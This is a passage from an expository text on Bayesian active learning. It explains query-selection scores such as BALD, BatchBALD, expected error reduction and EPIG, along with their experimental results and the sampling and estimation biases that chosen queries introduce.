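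The noise correction was most clearly useful on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary, where both predictive entropy and vote-counting committees did poorly. On many of the real datasets, predictive entropy did as well as BALD, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that those datasets contain little noise. BALD sometimes did badly on its first few queries. The researchers suspected that settings they had fixed in advance, such as how smooth the functions should be, made the model overfit when it had almost no data. Choosing the first few items at random usually avoids the problem.

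### Neural networks and approximate posteriors

A neural network may have millions of weights, and nobody can compute the exact posterior over them. Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, used Monte Carlo dropout instead, and treated each version of the network, with different random parts switched off, as a draw from an approximate posterior. If version $t$ of $T$ gives class $c$ a probability of $p_c^t$, and $\bar p_c$ is the average over the versions, the estimated BALD score is

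$$-\sum_c \bar p_c \log_2 \bar p_c + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_c p_c^t \log_2 p_c^t.$$

An *ensemble* applies the same formula to $T$ networks that start from different random weights and train separately. This requires $T$ full training runs instead of one. The score can't exceed $\log_2 T$ bits, because learning which of the $T$ networks is right can't provide more information than that. The maximum is about 2.3 bits for five networks, and the score is always zero for a single network.

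Gal and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They started with 20 labelled images, queried ten at a time, and averaged the results of three runs. The table shows how many images they had to query with each rule.

| Selection rule | For 10% error | For 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Average standard deviation | 230 | 695 |
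| Random selection | 255 | 835 |

All the scores used predictions from dropout. Least confidence, called "variation ratios" in the paper, did slightly better than BALD even though it makes no correction for noise. Handwritten digits are mostly unambiguous, so there may have been little noise to avoid. The average standard deviation of the class probabilities across versions of the network also measures disagreement, but it saved few labels, so how a learner measures disagreement matters a great deal.

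They also repeated the comparison of BALD, least confidence and entropy using an ordinary network that made each prediction once, without dropout. All three did better with dropout, both early on and by the end. This is unsurprising for BALD, because a single fixed network gives every item a score of zero, so the learner cannot rank them.

Gal and colleagues also tested BALD on a noisier dataset of 900 photographs of skin lesions, 173 of which showed melanoma. The model learned to rank malignant images above benign ones faster with BALD than with random selection, and BALD requested more of the malignant images. After four rounds of 100 queries, the BALD-trained model ranked them better than a model trained on the whole pool. They suggest this was because BALD avoided near-identical images with conflicting labels, but they didn't test this explanation. Results also differed widely between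 their two random test sets of 200 images. Least confidence failed on this dataset because it gave every image in the pool the same score.

BALD suits tasks where people legitimately disagree. In the Galaxy Zoo project, about 40 volunteers classify each galaxy image. Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019, *Galaxy Zoo*) trained networks to predict the share of volunteers who would give each answer. Another set of answers teaches the learner little if every version of the network predicts that half the volunteers will see a smooth galaxy, but it teaches more if some versions predict 90% and others 10%. In simulations, BALD needed up to 35–60% fewer labelled galaxies than random selection, depending on the feature.

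BALD depends on how well the sampled networks represent the true posterior. Houlsby and colleagues measured how much information is lost with a poor approximation on a cancer dataset, using extensive sampling as the standard. With expectation propagation, the chosen query provided about 7.5% less information than the best one available. With the cruder Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the single most probable function, the loss was about 41%. The formula for the score accounted for a loss of only 0.16% when the posterior was accurate.

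The dropout rate is an arbitrary choice, but a higher rate makes the model appear more uncertain on average. Walmsley and colleagues used 0.5 by convention. As with any committee, if the sampled networks all make the same confident mistake on an item, they don't disagree, so BALD gives the item a low score.

### Scoring a batch together

Retraining a large network after every label is slow, and a specialist labeling medical scans won't wait for it after each one. Learners therefore usually request labels in batches. The simplest method is to choose the items with the highest BALD scores, but these are often nearly identical.

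A pool might contain question B, a near-copy of B, and a question C that divides the hypotheses differently. On C, half of each camp predicts 0.9 and half predicts 0.1, which gives it a score of 0.53 bits. A learner that picks two questions by their individual scores takes B and its copy, whose scores add up to 1.43 bits. Their answers together provide only 0.88 bits, because the copy's answer mostly repeats the information in B's. B and C together would provide 1.24 bits.

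Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, replaced the sum of separate scores with the mutual information between the hypothesis and all the answers in the batch:

$$H[y_1,\ldots,y_b] - \sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[y_i \mid \theta]\big].$$

The joint entropy counts shared information only once. The noise terms still add up, because the answers are independent once the hypothesis is known.

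A large pool has too many possible batches to check them all, so BatchBALD builds one greedily. It starts with the item that has the highest BALD score, then repeatedly adds the item that raises the joint score most. An item never adds more to a large batch than to a smaller part of that batch. This property of diminishing returns, called *submodularity*, guarantees that the greedy batch has at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the joint information in the best batch of the same size. The guarantee applies to information as measured under the approximate posterior, not directly to accuracy.

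The joint entropy takes a lot of computation, because ten images with ten classes have ten billion possible combinations of labels. Kirsch and colleagues computed it exactly for roughly the first four images in a batch, then switched to random samples of the combinations. Each sampled network also had to keep the same parts switched off for every image, since otherwise the estimate wouldn't reflect that the predictions for different images depend on the same weights. *Speeding Up BatchBALD* (2023) proposes a family of approximations, called k-BALD, to reduce the computation.

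Kirsch and colleagues reported the median of six runs in each experiment. On MNIST, with batches of ten, BatchBALD reached 95% accuracy with 200 labels, while ordinary BALD needed 250. BatchBALD did nearly as well as BALD with one query at a time and took much less total time. As the batch size grew to 40, ordinary BALD got much worse, while BatchBALD got only slightly worse. When the pool contained three slightly different copies of each image, ordinary BALD did worse than random selection, but BatchBALD kept its advantage.

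Results on harder datasets were mixed. On EMNIST, which adds letters to the digits for a total of 47 classes, ordinary BALD couldn't beat random selection even with batches of five. BatchBALD beat both and chose a more even mix of classes. On CINIC-10, a set of 270,000 small photographs, BatchBALD reached 59% accuracy with 1,170 labels, 12% fewer than the 1,330 BALD needed.

Kirsch and colleagues warn that neither method works well when some classes are much more common than others in the population, because both try to learn about every class, however rare. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, trace this to the score, which doesn't account for which items the model will be used on.

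### When looking one step ahead is enough

BALD chooses each query for its immediate expected information gain, without considering later queries. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) attributes this one-step rule to Lindley, who proposed repeatedly running the experiment with the largest expected gain until the total information gained reached a preset amount. The paper also notes that the best sequence sometimes begins with modest gains because they make larger ones possible later.

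The rule has a strong guarantee when answers contain no noise. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, consider a learner that must identify the true hypothesis from a finite list, where each hypothesis fixes the outcome of every test. If all tests cost the same, the greedy learner's expected number of tests is at most

$$\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$$

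times the smallest possible, where $p_{\min}$ is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, the factor is 7.9. Finding a strategy with a guarantee that grows more slowly than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm probably can't do much better in the worst case.

The proof measures a test's benefit by the total probability of the hypotheses it is likely to eliminate. This expected benefit never increases as the learner receives answers, a property Golovin and colleagues call *adaptive submodularity*. But noisy answers rarely eliminate a hypothesis, and a surprising answer can increase the information a question is expected to provide. Suppose a learner is 99% sure that the first camp is right about question B. The expected gain from asking B is only 0.04 bits. If the answer contradicts that camp, the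 learner's confidence in it drops to 84%, and the expected gain from asking a fresh copy of B rises to 0.43 bits.

To handle noise, Golovin and colleagues treat each combination of a hypothesis and a pattern of errors as a separate hypothesis. This makes the answers noiseless, and the learner only has to find out which group of combinations contains the truth. Greedy selection can do very badly at this. For example, there might be 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, where test 1 checks whether the first is true, test 2 checks the second, and so on. If the learner only needs to know whether hypothesis 1,000 is true, test 1,000 settles it. A greedy rule for identifying the exact hypothesis scores all 1,000 tests equally and may need about 500 of them.

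Measuring information about the group instead of the exact hypothesis fixes this example but not the general problem. Suppose two fair coins have been tossed and covered, and the learner wants to know whether they match. Uncovering one coin provides no information about this, but uncovering both answers the question. A one-step rule scores each coin at zero and ranks any question with a tiny gain above them. Golovin and colleagues prove that, because tests can complement each other in this way, the greedy rule can need on the order of $n/\log n$ times as many tests as the optimal policy, where $n$ is the number of hypotheses. BatchBALD's guarantee excludes such cases by assuming that answers are independent given the quantity the learner is trying to find out. The coins violate this assumption because, once the learner knows whether they match, seeing one reveals the other.

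Their alternative, EC², links every two hypotheses that belong to different groups and weights each link by the product of their probabilities. A test cuts a link when it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses. The learner picks the test that cuts the most weight on average, and in the example with 1,000 hypotheses this is the right test from the start. The expected number of tests is at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times the optimum, where $p_{\min}$ is now the probability of the least likely combination of hypothesis and errors.

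Other guarantees have their own conditions. The method in *Greedy Approximation Algorithms for Active Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2021) repeats each chosen test enough times to make its result reliable, then applies the theory for noiseless tests. This works if the noise is independent across repetitions, but not if an annotator makes the same mistake every time. *Greedy Adaptive Compression in Signal-Plus-Noise Models* (2012) gives conditions under which greedy selection is exactly optimal for measurements with added noise, along with examples where it isn't. None of these results covers a neural network with an approximate posterior.

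Golovin and colleagues also tested how much the worst cases matter in practice. They simulated people choosing between pairs of lotteries with payoffs of −10, 0 or 10 dollars, and tried to identify which of four economic theories had produced the choices. The simulated people sometimes chose the lottery that their theory rated lower. When the theories' parameters were known, a fast approximation of EC² did best, information gain came next, and both beat random questions. Uncertainty sampling did significantly worse than random questions. When the parameters were uncertain, the approximation of EC² did marginally worse than information gain, even though information gain has no comparable guarantee.

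## Choosing by expected error reduction

Learning more about which hypothesis is true improves a learner's predictions only if the remaining hypotheses disagree about items it will meet. *Expected error reduction* instead scores a query by the error that would remain after the answer. Earlier researchers had calculated this exactly for two simple regression problems, but most classifiers have no such formula. Roy and McCallum (2001), in *Toward Optimal Active Learning Through Sampling Estimation of Error Reduction*, estimated it by trying out every possible answer:

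1. Fit a classifier to the labels so far.
2. Take a candidate from the pool and one of its possible labels. Add the pair to the training set, as if the oracle had given that answer, and refit the classifier.
3. Estimate the refitted classifier's error over the pool.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the candidate's other possible labels. Average the estimated errors, weighting each label by the probability the current classifier gives it.
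5. Do this for every candidate, and query the one with the lowest average.

Write $D$ for the labelled data, $U$ for the pool and $P_D(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a classifier trained on $D$ gives to label $y$ for item $x$. The learner queries the $x$ with the lowest value of

$$\sum_{y} P_D(y \mid x)\,\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} H\big[P_{D+(x,y)}(\cdot \mid u)\big].$$

The entropy $H$ is the refitted classifier's estimate of its own *log loss* on item $u$. Log loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. To estimate the error rate instead, the learner replaces $H$ with the least-confidence score, 1 minus the largest class probability. Expected error reduction applies these scores to the whole pool after refitting, whereas uncertainty sampling applies them to the candidate before it is labelled.

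### Ten duplicates and an outlier

Suppose a pool contains ten near-identical messages and one outlier. The learner knows that the ten share a label, which is positive with probability 0.6. The outlier is positive with probability 0.5, and its label is independent of theirs. The oracle makes no mistakes.

With no further labels, the learner's best guess for the ten duplicates is "positive", which gives 10 × 0.4 = 4 expected mistakes. The outlier adds 0.5, for a total of 4.5. Labeling the outlier removes only that 0.5 and leaves 4.0, while labeling any one of the duplicates reveals the label of all ten and leaves only the outlier's 0.5.

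| | Query a duplicate | Query the outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 0.97 | 1 |
| BALD score (bits) | 0.97 | 1 |
| Expected mistakes left | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Total entropy left in the pool (bits) | 1 | 9.71 |

Predictive entropy and BALD give the same scores because the labels contain no noise, and both choose the outlier. Expected error reduction chooses a duplicate under either loss. With only these eleven messages, querying the outlier first does little harm, because a second query reveals the remaining labels. But if the pool held a hundred unrelated outliers like this one, BALD would query all hundred before any duplicate.

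### Computing cost and results on text

The basic procedure refits the model once for each possible label of each candidate. With 1,000 documents and two classes, that is 2,000 refits per query, and each refitted classifier has to make predictions for the whole pool. If a neural network takes a minute to train, choosing one query from 10,000 images in ten classes would take 69 days.

Roy and McCallum made the method practical by using *naive Bayes*, a text classifier that works from word counts. Refitting it only requires adding one document's counts. They also limited each search to 250 randomly chosen candidates. Naive Bayes treats words as independent evidence, so its probabilities tend to be too close to 0 or 1. Roy and McCallum made these probabilities less extreme by averaging the predictions of three classifiers trained with bagging. Choosing a query typically took less than a second,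 while a person needs 30 seconds or more to label a document.

They compared their method with random selection, uncertainty sampling and a three-member committee that favoured documents typical of the pool. The table shows roughly how many queries their method and the committee each needed to reach the same accuracy, averaged over repeated runs.

| Task | Accuracy | Expected error reduction | Committee |
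|---|---|---|---|
| Computer graphics or X Window posts | 77% | 16 | 68 |
| PC hardware or Microsoft Windows posts | 75% | 42 | 70 |
| One type of engineering job or five others | 82% | 5 | 36 |

The first result is the strongest. In that experiment, nearly all of the first ten documents the method queried were tutorials or FAQs, which probably share vocabulary with many other posts. The job result is less impressive than it looks because the data contained equal numbers of advertisements for six types of job. If the test set kept that mix, a classifier that always predicted "one of the other five" would be right 83% of the time.

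These results all used log loss. When Roy and McCallum tried to minimise the error rate directly, performance was "essentially random", and they had no explanation.

### The classifier estimates its own errors

To calculate the expected error exactly, the learner would need the true probability of each answer and the true labels of the pool. It has neither, so it uses its classifier's probabilities for both. The resulting estimate counts confident mistakes as correct predictions. In the earlier example of a band of positives, this learner would therefore also miss the negatives on the right.

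Roy and McCallum recognised that their score favours labels that reinforce the classifier's existing predictions. They argued that this is reasonable because the most useful labels usually agree with most of those predictions. Evans, Adams and Anagnostopoulos (2015), in *Estimating Optimal Active Learning via Model Retraining Improvement*, treat the problem as one of statistical estimation. They define the quantity the learner ought to maximise, which they call *model retraining improvement*, as

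$$Q(x) = L(D) - \sum_y p(y \mid x)\,L\big(D+(x,y)\big).$$

$L(D)$ is the true risk of a classifier trained on $D$, and $p(y \mid x)$ is the true probability of each answer.

They calculated $Q$ exactly for a simple problem with two equally common classes. Items are numbers drawn from normal distributions centred at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 1. The classifier estimates the two centres and puts its boundary halfway between them. When the boundary was too far to the right, the best query was a negative number, because its label would move the boundary left. Uncertainty sampling queries at the boundary, which was not the best choice in any of the four cases they examined. When the boundary was in the right place, every possible query made the classifier worse on average.

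In the same problem, a classifier's estimate of its own error can be badly wrong. Suppose it has nine labels from each class and has estimated both centres correctly, so its error rate is 15.9%. The pool also contains a stray item at 11, which the classifier gives a probability of almost 1 of being positive. Adding that label moves the estimated positive centre from 1 to 2 and the boundary from 0 to 0.5, which raises the true error rate to 18.8%. But moving the estimated centres further apart also makes the classifier's probabilities more extreme. The error rate calculated from those probabilities falls to about 10.8%, so expected error reduction would score this harmful query as a large improvement.

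Evans and colleagues estimated the error from the labelled data instead. Their simpler algorithm trains and tests the classifier on the same labels, so it underestimates the error. The other, bootstrapMRI, draws three random resamples of the labelled data. It uses one to estimate the probability of each answer, one to refit the classifier and one to test it, and repeats this 25 times. This reduces the bias but can't eliminate it, because about 63% of the items in the test resample also appear in the training resample.

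Evans and colleagues also argue that an unbiased estimate of $Q$ should beat random selection, however noisy it is. Suppose there are two candidates, and each estimate is the true improvement plus random noise of the same average size. The better candidate gets the higher estimate more than half the time, while random selection picks it exactly half the time. They suggest that this may extend to larger pools, but the extension depends on the estimates being equally noisy. If 99 good candidates have exact estimates and one useless candidate has an extremely noisy one, the useless candidate ranks first about half the time, while random selection would pick it 1% of the time. They don't show that an unbiased estimator exists.

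They tested six types of classifier on three groups of problems. BootstrapMRI beat random selection in 15 of the 18 combinations, while the simpler algorithm did so in 9 and Roy and McCallum's rule in only 2. However, they used the version of the rule that minimises the error rate, which Roy and McCallum had already found to be no better than random selection. The results therefore provide little evidence about the log-loss version. Ordinary entropy sampling beat random selection in 14 combinations and needed far less computing than bootstrapMRI.

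*A Benchmark and Comparison of Active Learning for Logistic Regression* (2016) describes another method, by Guo and Greiner, which scores each query by the answer that would give the lowest estimated error instead of averaging over the possible answers. The method does not rely on the predicted probabilities of the answers, but the learner still estimates its error from its own predictions on unlabelled items.

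### Why minimising mistakes can fail

*Active Learning with Expected Error Reduction* (Mussmann, Reisler and colleagues, 2022) offers a likely explanation for the failure of the error-rate version. Suppose an item is positive with probability 0.9, and the answer to some query will change this to 0.98 or 0.82 with equal probability. The best guess is "positive" in every case. The expected error is 0.1 before the query and still 0.1 afterwards, the average of 0.02 and 0.18. The query therefore scores zero, although it reduces the expected entropy from 0.47 to 0.41 bits.

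A single label often changes none of the learner's best guesses, so many candidates can tie at zero expected error reduction, even though some would help the learner make better guesses after a few more labels. Log loss can reflect this gradual progress because it depends on the learner's predicted probabilities. Minimising log loss at each step can therefore lead to fewer mistakes in the long run than minimising mistakes at each step.

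Mussmann and colleagues also found a way to avoid refitting the model for each candidate. Their learner samples several versions of a neural network with Monte Carlo dropout and checks whether the versions' predictions for two items vary together. Suppose half the versions give both items a probability of 0.95 of being positive, and the other half give both 0.05. Averaged over the versions, the chance that both are positive is 0.4525, so the learner can calculate that a positive label for one item would raise the other's probability from 0.5 to 0.905.

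They tested the method on seven image datasets. The initial labels came from the same population as the test images in one set of experiments and from a different population in another. The log-loss version clearly beat random selection in 10 of the 14 experiments and tied in the rest. It beat BALD in four and tied in ten, with the widest gaps when the populations differed. Many of the differences were small. When the populations matched, the log-loss version's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, averaged 81.7% over the whole run, compared with 81.6% for BALD and 80.7% for random selection. On wildlife-camera pictures, the figures were 92.5%, 91.8% and 88.0%.

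### Information about predictions

Bickford Smith and colleagues reached nearly the same score by starting from BALD. They replaced information about the hypothesis with information about the label $y_*$ of a target item $x_*$, drawn at random from the population on which people will use the model. The *expected predictive information gain*, or EPIG, is

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\Big[H[y_* \mid x_*, D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[H[y_* \mid x_*, x, y, D]\big]\Big].$$

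EPIG is the mutual information between the candidate's label and the target's label, averaged over targets. The entropy of the target's label before the query doesn't depend on which candidate is queried, so maximising EPIG means minimising the expected entropy after the query. For a Bayesian classifier, this is expected error reduction with log loss. If the targets are the eleven messages in the earlier example, EPIG is 0.88 bits for querying a duplicate and 0.09 bits for querying the outlier.

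MacKay proposed a version of this idea in 1992 for a fixed set of target items, and *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) revived it under the name expected predictive information gain (EPIG).

The difference between BALD and EPIG is the information that doesn't help with the target:

$$I(y;\theta) = I(y;y_*) + I(y;\theta \mid y_*).$$

BALD scores a candidate by the left side, while EPIG uses only the first term on the right. In the example with two groups of network versions, the candidate's label provides 0.71 bits about which version is correct but only 0.55 bits about the other item's label.

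A learner can gain unlimited information about a function while learning almost nothing about the part it has to predict. Bickford Smith and colleagues describe a Gaussian process that has to predict a function for inputs between 0 and 1. A measurement far outside this interval provides half a bit of information about the function as a whole, but almost none about the function within the interval. The learner can take any number of these measurements, spaced far apart, and gain half a bit from each.

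For the same reason, BALD can perform poorly when the pool is large. In an artificial problem with two classes, Bickford Smith and colleagues gave the learner a pool of 100,000 items and a budget of 50 labels. BALD did much worse than random selection because it kept querying extreme points unlike almost everything else. The pool and the test items came from the same population, but a larger random sample contains more extreme points. EPIG avoided these points because their labels gave little information about typical items.

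EPIG matched or beat BALD on three standard datasets, using random forests and neural networks. It also did better on all three versions of a handwritten-digit task. Its lead was largest when the model only had to tell 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits, with "neither" as the label for the other eight. EPIG still did well when the researchers drew the target items from this mixed pool, so it may be useful even without exact knowledge of what the model will have to predict.

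EPIG doesn't require refitting, but for classification it takes more computation than BALD because the learner repeats the calculation for each sampled target. It also fixes one fault of the original method by scoring the stray item at 11 almost zero. That item's label is almost certain, and the mutual information between two labels can't exceed the entropy of either one.

EPIG still takes all its probabilities from the model, so it is zero wherever the model is wrongly certain. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) points out that EPIG also does not measure how a query would help a Gaussian process learn settings such as its smoothness.

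Hu and Mussmann (2025) extend EPIG to batches of queries in *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling*. They use Bayesian logistic regression on features from large pretrained models, and report better results than other methods across several datasets. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies EPIG to a *tabular foundation model*, a pretrained network that takes labelled rows of a table as input and predicts the labels of other rows. The learner can try out an answer by adding it to the input, much as Roy and McCallum did, but without changing the network's weights.

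### Matching the score to the purpose

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes learning about a model's parameters from lowering its final loss. For a single label, BALD is the best choice for learning about the parameters. Expected error reduction is best for lowering the final loss if the learner knows the true probabilities. BALD therefore makes sense when the parameters matter in themselves, or when nobody yet knows what the model will predict.

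EPIG is suitable when the future population is known, or when the learner has unlabelled examples from it. The choice of population can reverse the ranking of queries. In the example with the duplicates, suppose that messages like the outlier, all sharing its label, will make up a fraction $w$ of future cases, and messages like the duplicates will make up the rest. Querying the outlier then scores $w$ bits and querying a duplicate scores $0.97(1-w)$ bits, so the outlier is the better query when $w$ exceeds about 49%.

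Expected error reduction can also weight mistakes by their severity, which neither BALD nor EPIG does. Suppose missing a disease has a loss of 9 and treating a healthy patient has a loss of 1. If a patient has a 50% chance of having the disease, treatment is the better choice, with an expected loss of 0.5. At a 10% chance, treating and not treating both have an expected loss of 0.9. A perfect test would therefore reduce the expected loss by 0.9 for the second patient and only 0.5 for the first, although the first patient's diagnosis is more uncertain. If few answers would change a decision, though, this score has the same problem with ties as the error rate, and log loss may be a better guide until the learner has more labels.

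## How chosen queries distort what is learned

When an overconfident learner skips part of the population, it may never discover the mistake from the labels it collects elsewhere. Dasgupta gives a small example in which the mistake persists however many labels the learner collects.

### A group the learner never asks about

The items lie on a line in four groups, which hold 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the population. The hypothesis class again contains only single cuts. The positions and labels below are one arrangement that produces the error rates in Dasgupta's example.

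| Group | Position | Share of population | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0 to 20 | 45% | Negative |
| Overlooked | 30 to 35 | 5% | Positive |
| Centre | 47.5 to 52.5 | 5% | Negative below 50, positive above |
| Far right | 80 to 100 | 45% | Positive |

No single cut classifies every item correctly. The best cut is at 25, which misclassifies only the left half of the centre group, for an error of 2.5%. A cut at 50 classifies the centre group correctly but misclassifies the whole overlooked group, for an error of 5%.

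If a learner starts with ten random labels, there is a 35% chance ($0.9^{10}$) that they all come from the two large groups. In that case, the learner puts its cut about halfway between those groups, near 50, and queries the nearest unlabelled item, which is in the centre group. From the answers to this and later queries, it soon locates the change from negative to positive at 50. Every label it has seen agrees with a cut there, and the nearest unlabelled item is still in the centre group, so it keeps querying that group and settles on the rule with 5% error. A learning method is *consistent* if its error approaches the best error in the class as the number of labels grows. This method is not consistent, because even unlimited labels can leave its error at 5% when the best rule has 2.5%.

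The mistake sustains itself. The first sample contains nothing from the overlooked group, so the fitted model extends the far-left group's negative label across it. The overlooked group is far from the boundary, so the model is confident about it and the learner doesn't query it. The training data still has no labels from the group that could correct the mistake, and the next version of the model is just as confident.

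A passive learner can start with the same gap, but one in twenty of its later labels comes from the overlooked group. After 400 random labels, it has about 20 from that group, which favour the cut at 25, and about 10 from the left half of the centre group, which favour the cut at 50. The cut at 25, which is the better one, fits more of the labels than the cut at 50 about 96% of the time.

"Forever" assumes an endless supply of items. In a pool of 10,000, the centre group has 500 items, and the learner moves on to the overlooked group once it has labelled them all. Moving the cut to 25 would then misclassify the 250 negatives it has labelled in the centre group, so a learner that minimises mistakes on its labelled items keeps its old rule until it has labelled more than 250 positives from the overlooked group. By then it has used about 750 labels, nearly twice as many as the passive learner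 needed.

Starting with a larger random sample of 44 labels reduces the chance of missing both small groups to 1%, but still leaves a 64% chance of missing a group that makes up 1% of the population. Dasgupta expects the problem to be worse in high dimensions, where a small group can lie in more places. Some algorithms avoid this problem by judging confidence from every cut that is still plausible instead of only the best one, as the next section explains.

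### Searching for rare documents

A random start is least practical when the target class is rare. If 1% of documents belong to it, labelling 1,000 random documents produces only about ten examples. People usually begin with a keyword search instead, which finds some kinds of target document more easily than others. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) gives the example of news about contraception. "The pill" is too ambiguous to search for, while "birth control" seems precise but returns coverage that leans heavily towards Catholic perspectives.

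One study tested whether active learning can correct for a biased starting sample. In its harder task, a classifier had to find hate speech directed at a religious group in social media comments. The target class made up 424 of the 31,587 training comments, or 1.34%. Each run began with 100 labelled comments, half of them from the target class. In the biased runs, all 50 target-class comments were directed at Muslims, the largest subgroup. The learner started with no examples from the other seven subgroups, which included Jews, Christians and atheists and made up 240 of the 424 target comments in the training set and 63 of the 110 in the test set.

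The learner then made ten rounds of 100 queries and retrained a small pretrained language model after each round. Silcock and Löwe compared random selection with eight active learning strategies and ran each 25 times. For five of these methods, the table shows the share of target comments in the test set that the final classifier found.

| Strategy | Omitted subgroups | Starting subgroup |
|---|---|---|
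| Random selection | 17% | 49% |
| Least confidence | 2% | 10% |
| BALD | 9% | 23% |
| Core-Set | 16% | 30% |
| Discriminative active learning | 55% | 53% |

The classifier trained on documents chosen by least confidence found about one of the 63 test comments from omitted subgroups, compared with 11 for random selection and 35 for discriminative active learning. Discriminative active learning trains a second classifier to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones, and queries the documents that look least like those already labelled. It doesn't use the main classifier's predicted probabilities, so misplaced confidence in those predictions can't cause it to neglect a group. Core-Set doesn't use them either, and queries documents far from any labelled one in the network's internal representation, but it did no better than random selection on the omitted subgroups. Silcock and Löwe couldn't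 explain the difference between the two methods.

Silcock and Löwe attribute the failure of least-confidence sampling to the feedback loop, in which the classifier confidently rejects comments about the omitted subgroups, so the learner rarely queries them. The learner's queries partly support this explanation. The omitted subgroups made up 64% of the target comments in the pool but only 39% of the target comments selected.

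The loop can't be the whole explanation, though. Least confidence selected 69 target comments, so about 27 came from the omitted subgroups. A thousand random queries would include only about eight from those subgroups, yet random selection produced a classifier that recognised far more of these comments. Even from an unbiased start, least confidence found only 5% of the target class. Silcock and Löwe didn't test why, but the roughly 930 other comments it queried may have contributed. They were close to the boundary, so many probably resembled the target class, and training on so many near misses could have taught the classifier to reject almost everything.

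The biased start did little harm in their other task, on news articles. The target class was world news and sport combined, and the learner started with examples of world news only. All eight active strategies found 86–91% of the sports articles, compared with 56% for random selection. Silcock and Löwe suggest that the classifier could already separate the target class well, so a few labelled sports articles were enough. With only two datasets, they can't say what makes a starting bias persist.

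Overall scores can hide missed subgroups. The usual score for a rare class is F1, which combines the share of target documents found with the share of flagged documents that are correct. On the hate speech task, the BADGE strategy scored 0.12 and discriminative active learning scored 0.16, and neither score was significantly below the best strategy's. But BADGE found 10% of the omitted subgroups, while discriminative active learning found 55%. More than four in five of the comments these classifiers flagged were false alarms, so none of them would be reliable in use.

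Nair and Foppa (2026), in *A Critical Examination of Active Learning Workflows in Materials Science*, warn of the same risk in materials databases, which contain too many examples of familiar chemistries and crystal structures. Active learning may worsen this imbalance if researchers don't identify it first, but it can also reduce it. They describe a method that selects crystals by how much structural information they add, without using a model's predictions. The method improved coverage of low-symmetry crystals, which are scarce in these databases, and models trained on its selections predicted better than models trained on random selections.

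### Skewed samples, skewed estimates and wrong rules

Choosing queries can have three separate effects, which are easy to confuse because they often occur together. The sample can be unrepresentative, the learner can misestimate how good a rule is, and the learner can end up with the wrong rule no matter how many labels it gets.

In the four-group example, suppose the learner has 20 random labels from the two large groups and 480 chosen labels from the centre group. The centre group then makes up 96% of the training data but only 5% of the population. This mismatch is *sampling bias*. It depends on which items are in the sample, not on any rule or loss function.

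A learner can't compute a rule's risk exactly, so it usually averages the rule's loss over its $M$ labelled items:

$$\tilde R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L_m,$$

where $L_m$ is the loss on item $m$. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, note that almost all active learning research uses this average, although it is generally biased when the learner has chosen the items. This error in the estimate is *active learning bias*. It can be large enough to reverse the ranking of two rules:

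| Rule | True error | Error on the 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cut at 25 | 2.5% | 48% |
| Cut at 50 | 5% | 0% |

The cut at 25 misclassifies the 240 or so negatives among the centre-group labels, so it looks terrible. None of its 48% error comes from *overfitting bias*, which arises from testing a rule on the data used to fit it, because the cut wasn't fitted to these labels. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, overfitting bias also affects learners that use random data, so removing active learning bias doesn't close the gap between a model's performance in training and in use.

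The lasting harm is that the learner settles on the cut at 50. It minimises a biased estimate of the risk, so the usual guarantee that it will approach the best rule no longer applies. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) uses "active learning bias" to mean the resulting extra risk of the trained model, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use it to mean an error in the estimate.

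A learner can find the right rule even when its sample is very skewed and its risk estimates are very poor. If it uses twenty queries of binary search to find a cut on a line with perfect labels, about half of them fall within 0.001 of the true cut. A rule that cuts 0.001 too far to the right has a true error of 0.1%, but it misclassifies about a quarter of the queried items. The search still finds the true cut, because the true cut makes no mistakes on any selection of items. In the four-group example, every cut makes mistakes somewhere, so the choice of items determines which mistakes count.

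### Why a Bayesian learner can ignore how it chose

MacKay argued in 1992 that a Bayesian learner doesn't need to correct for its choice of queries. His argument rests on the *likelihood principle*, which holds that observed data affect conclusions about a hypothesis only through how probable the hypothesis makes those data, so data the learner could have collected but didn't are irrelevant.

The derivation is short. Let $D_{t-1}$ be all the queries and answers before step $t$, and let $q(x_t \mid D_{t-1})$ be the probability that the learner picks item $x_t$ next. This can be any rule that uses only past data. For a learner that always takes the highest score, $q$ is 1 for that item and 0 for the rest. The probability of the complete record under a hypothesis $\theta$ is

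$$p(D_n \mid \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} q(x_t \mid D_{t-1})\, p(y_t \mid x_t, \theta).$$

Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior $p(\theta)$ and divides by the same expression averaged over all hypotheses:

$$p(\theta \mid D_n) = \frac{p(\theta)\prod_t q(x_t \mid D_{t-1})\prod_t p(y_t \mid x_t,\theta)}{\int p(\theta')\prod_t q(x_t \mid D_{t-1})\prod_t p(y_t \mid x_t,\theta')\,d\theta'}.$$

The selection probabilities don't contain $\theta$, so they come out of the integral and cancel:

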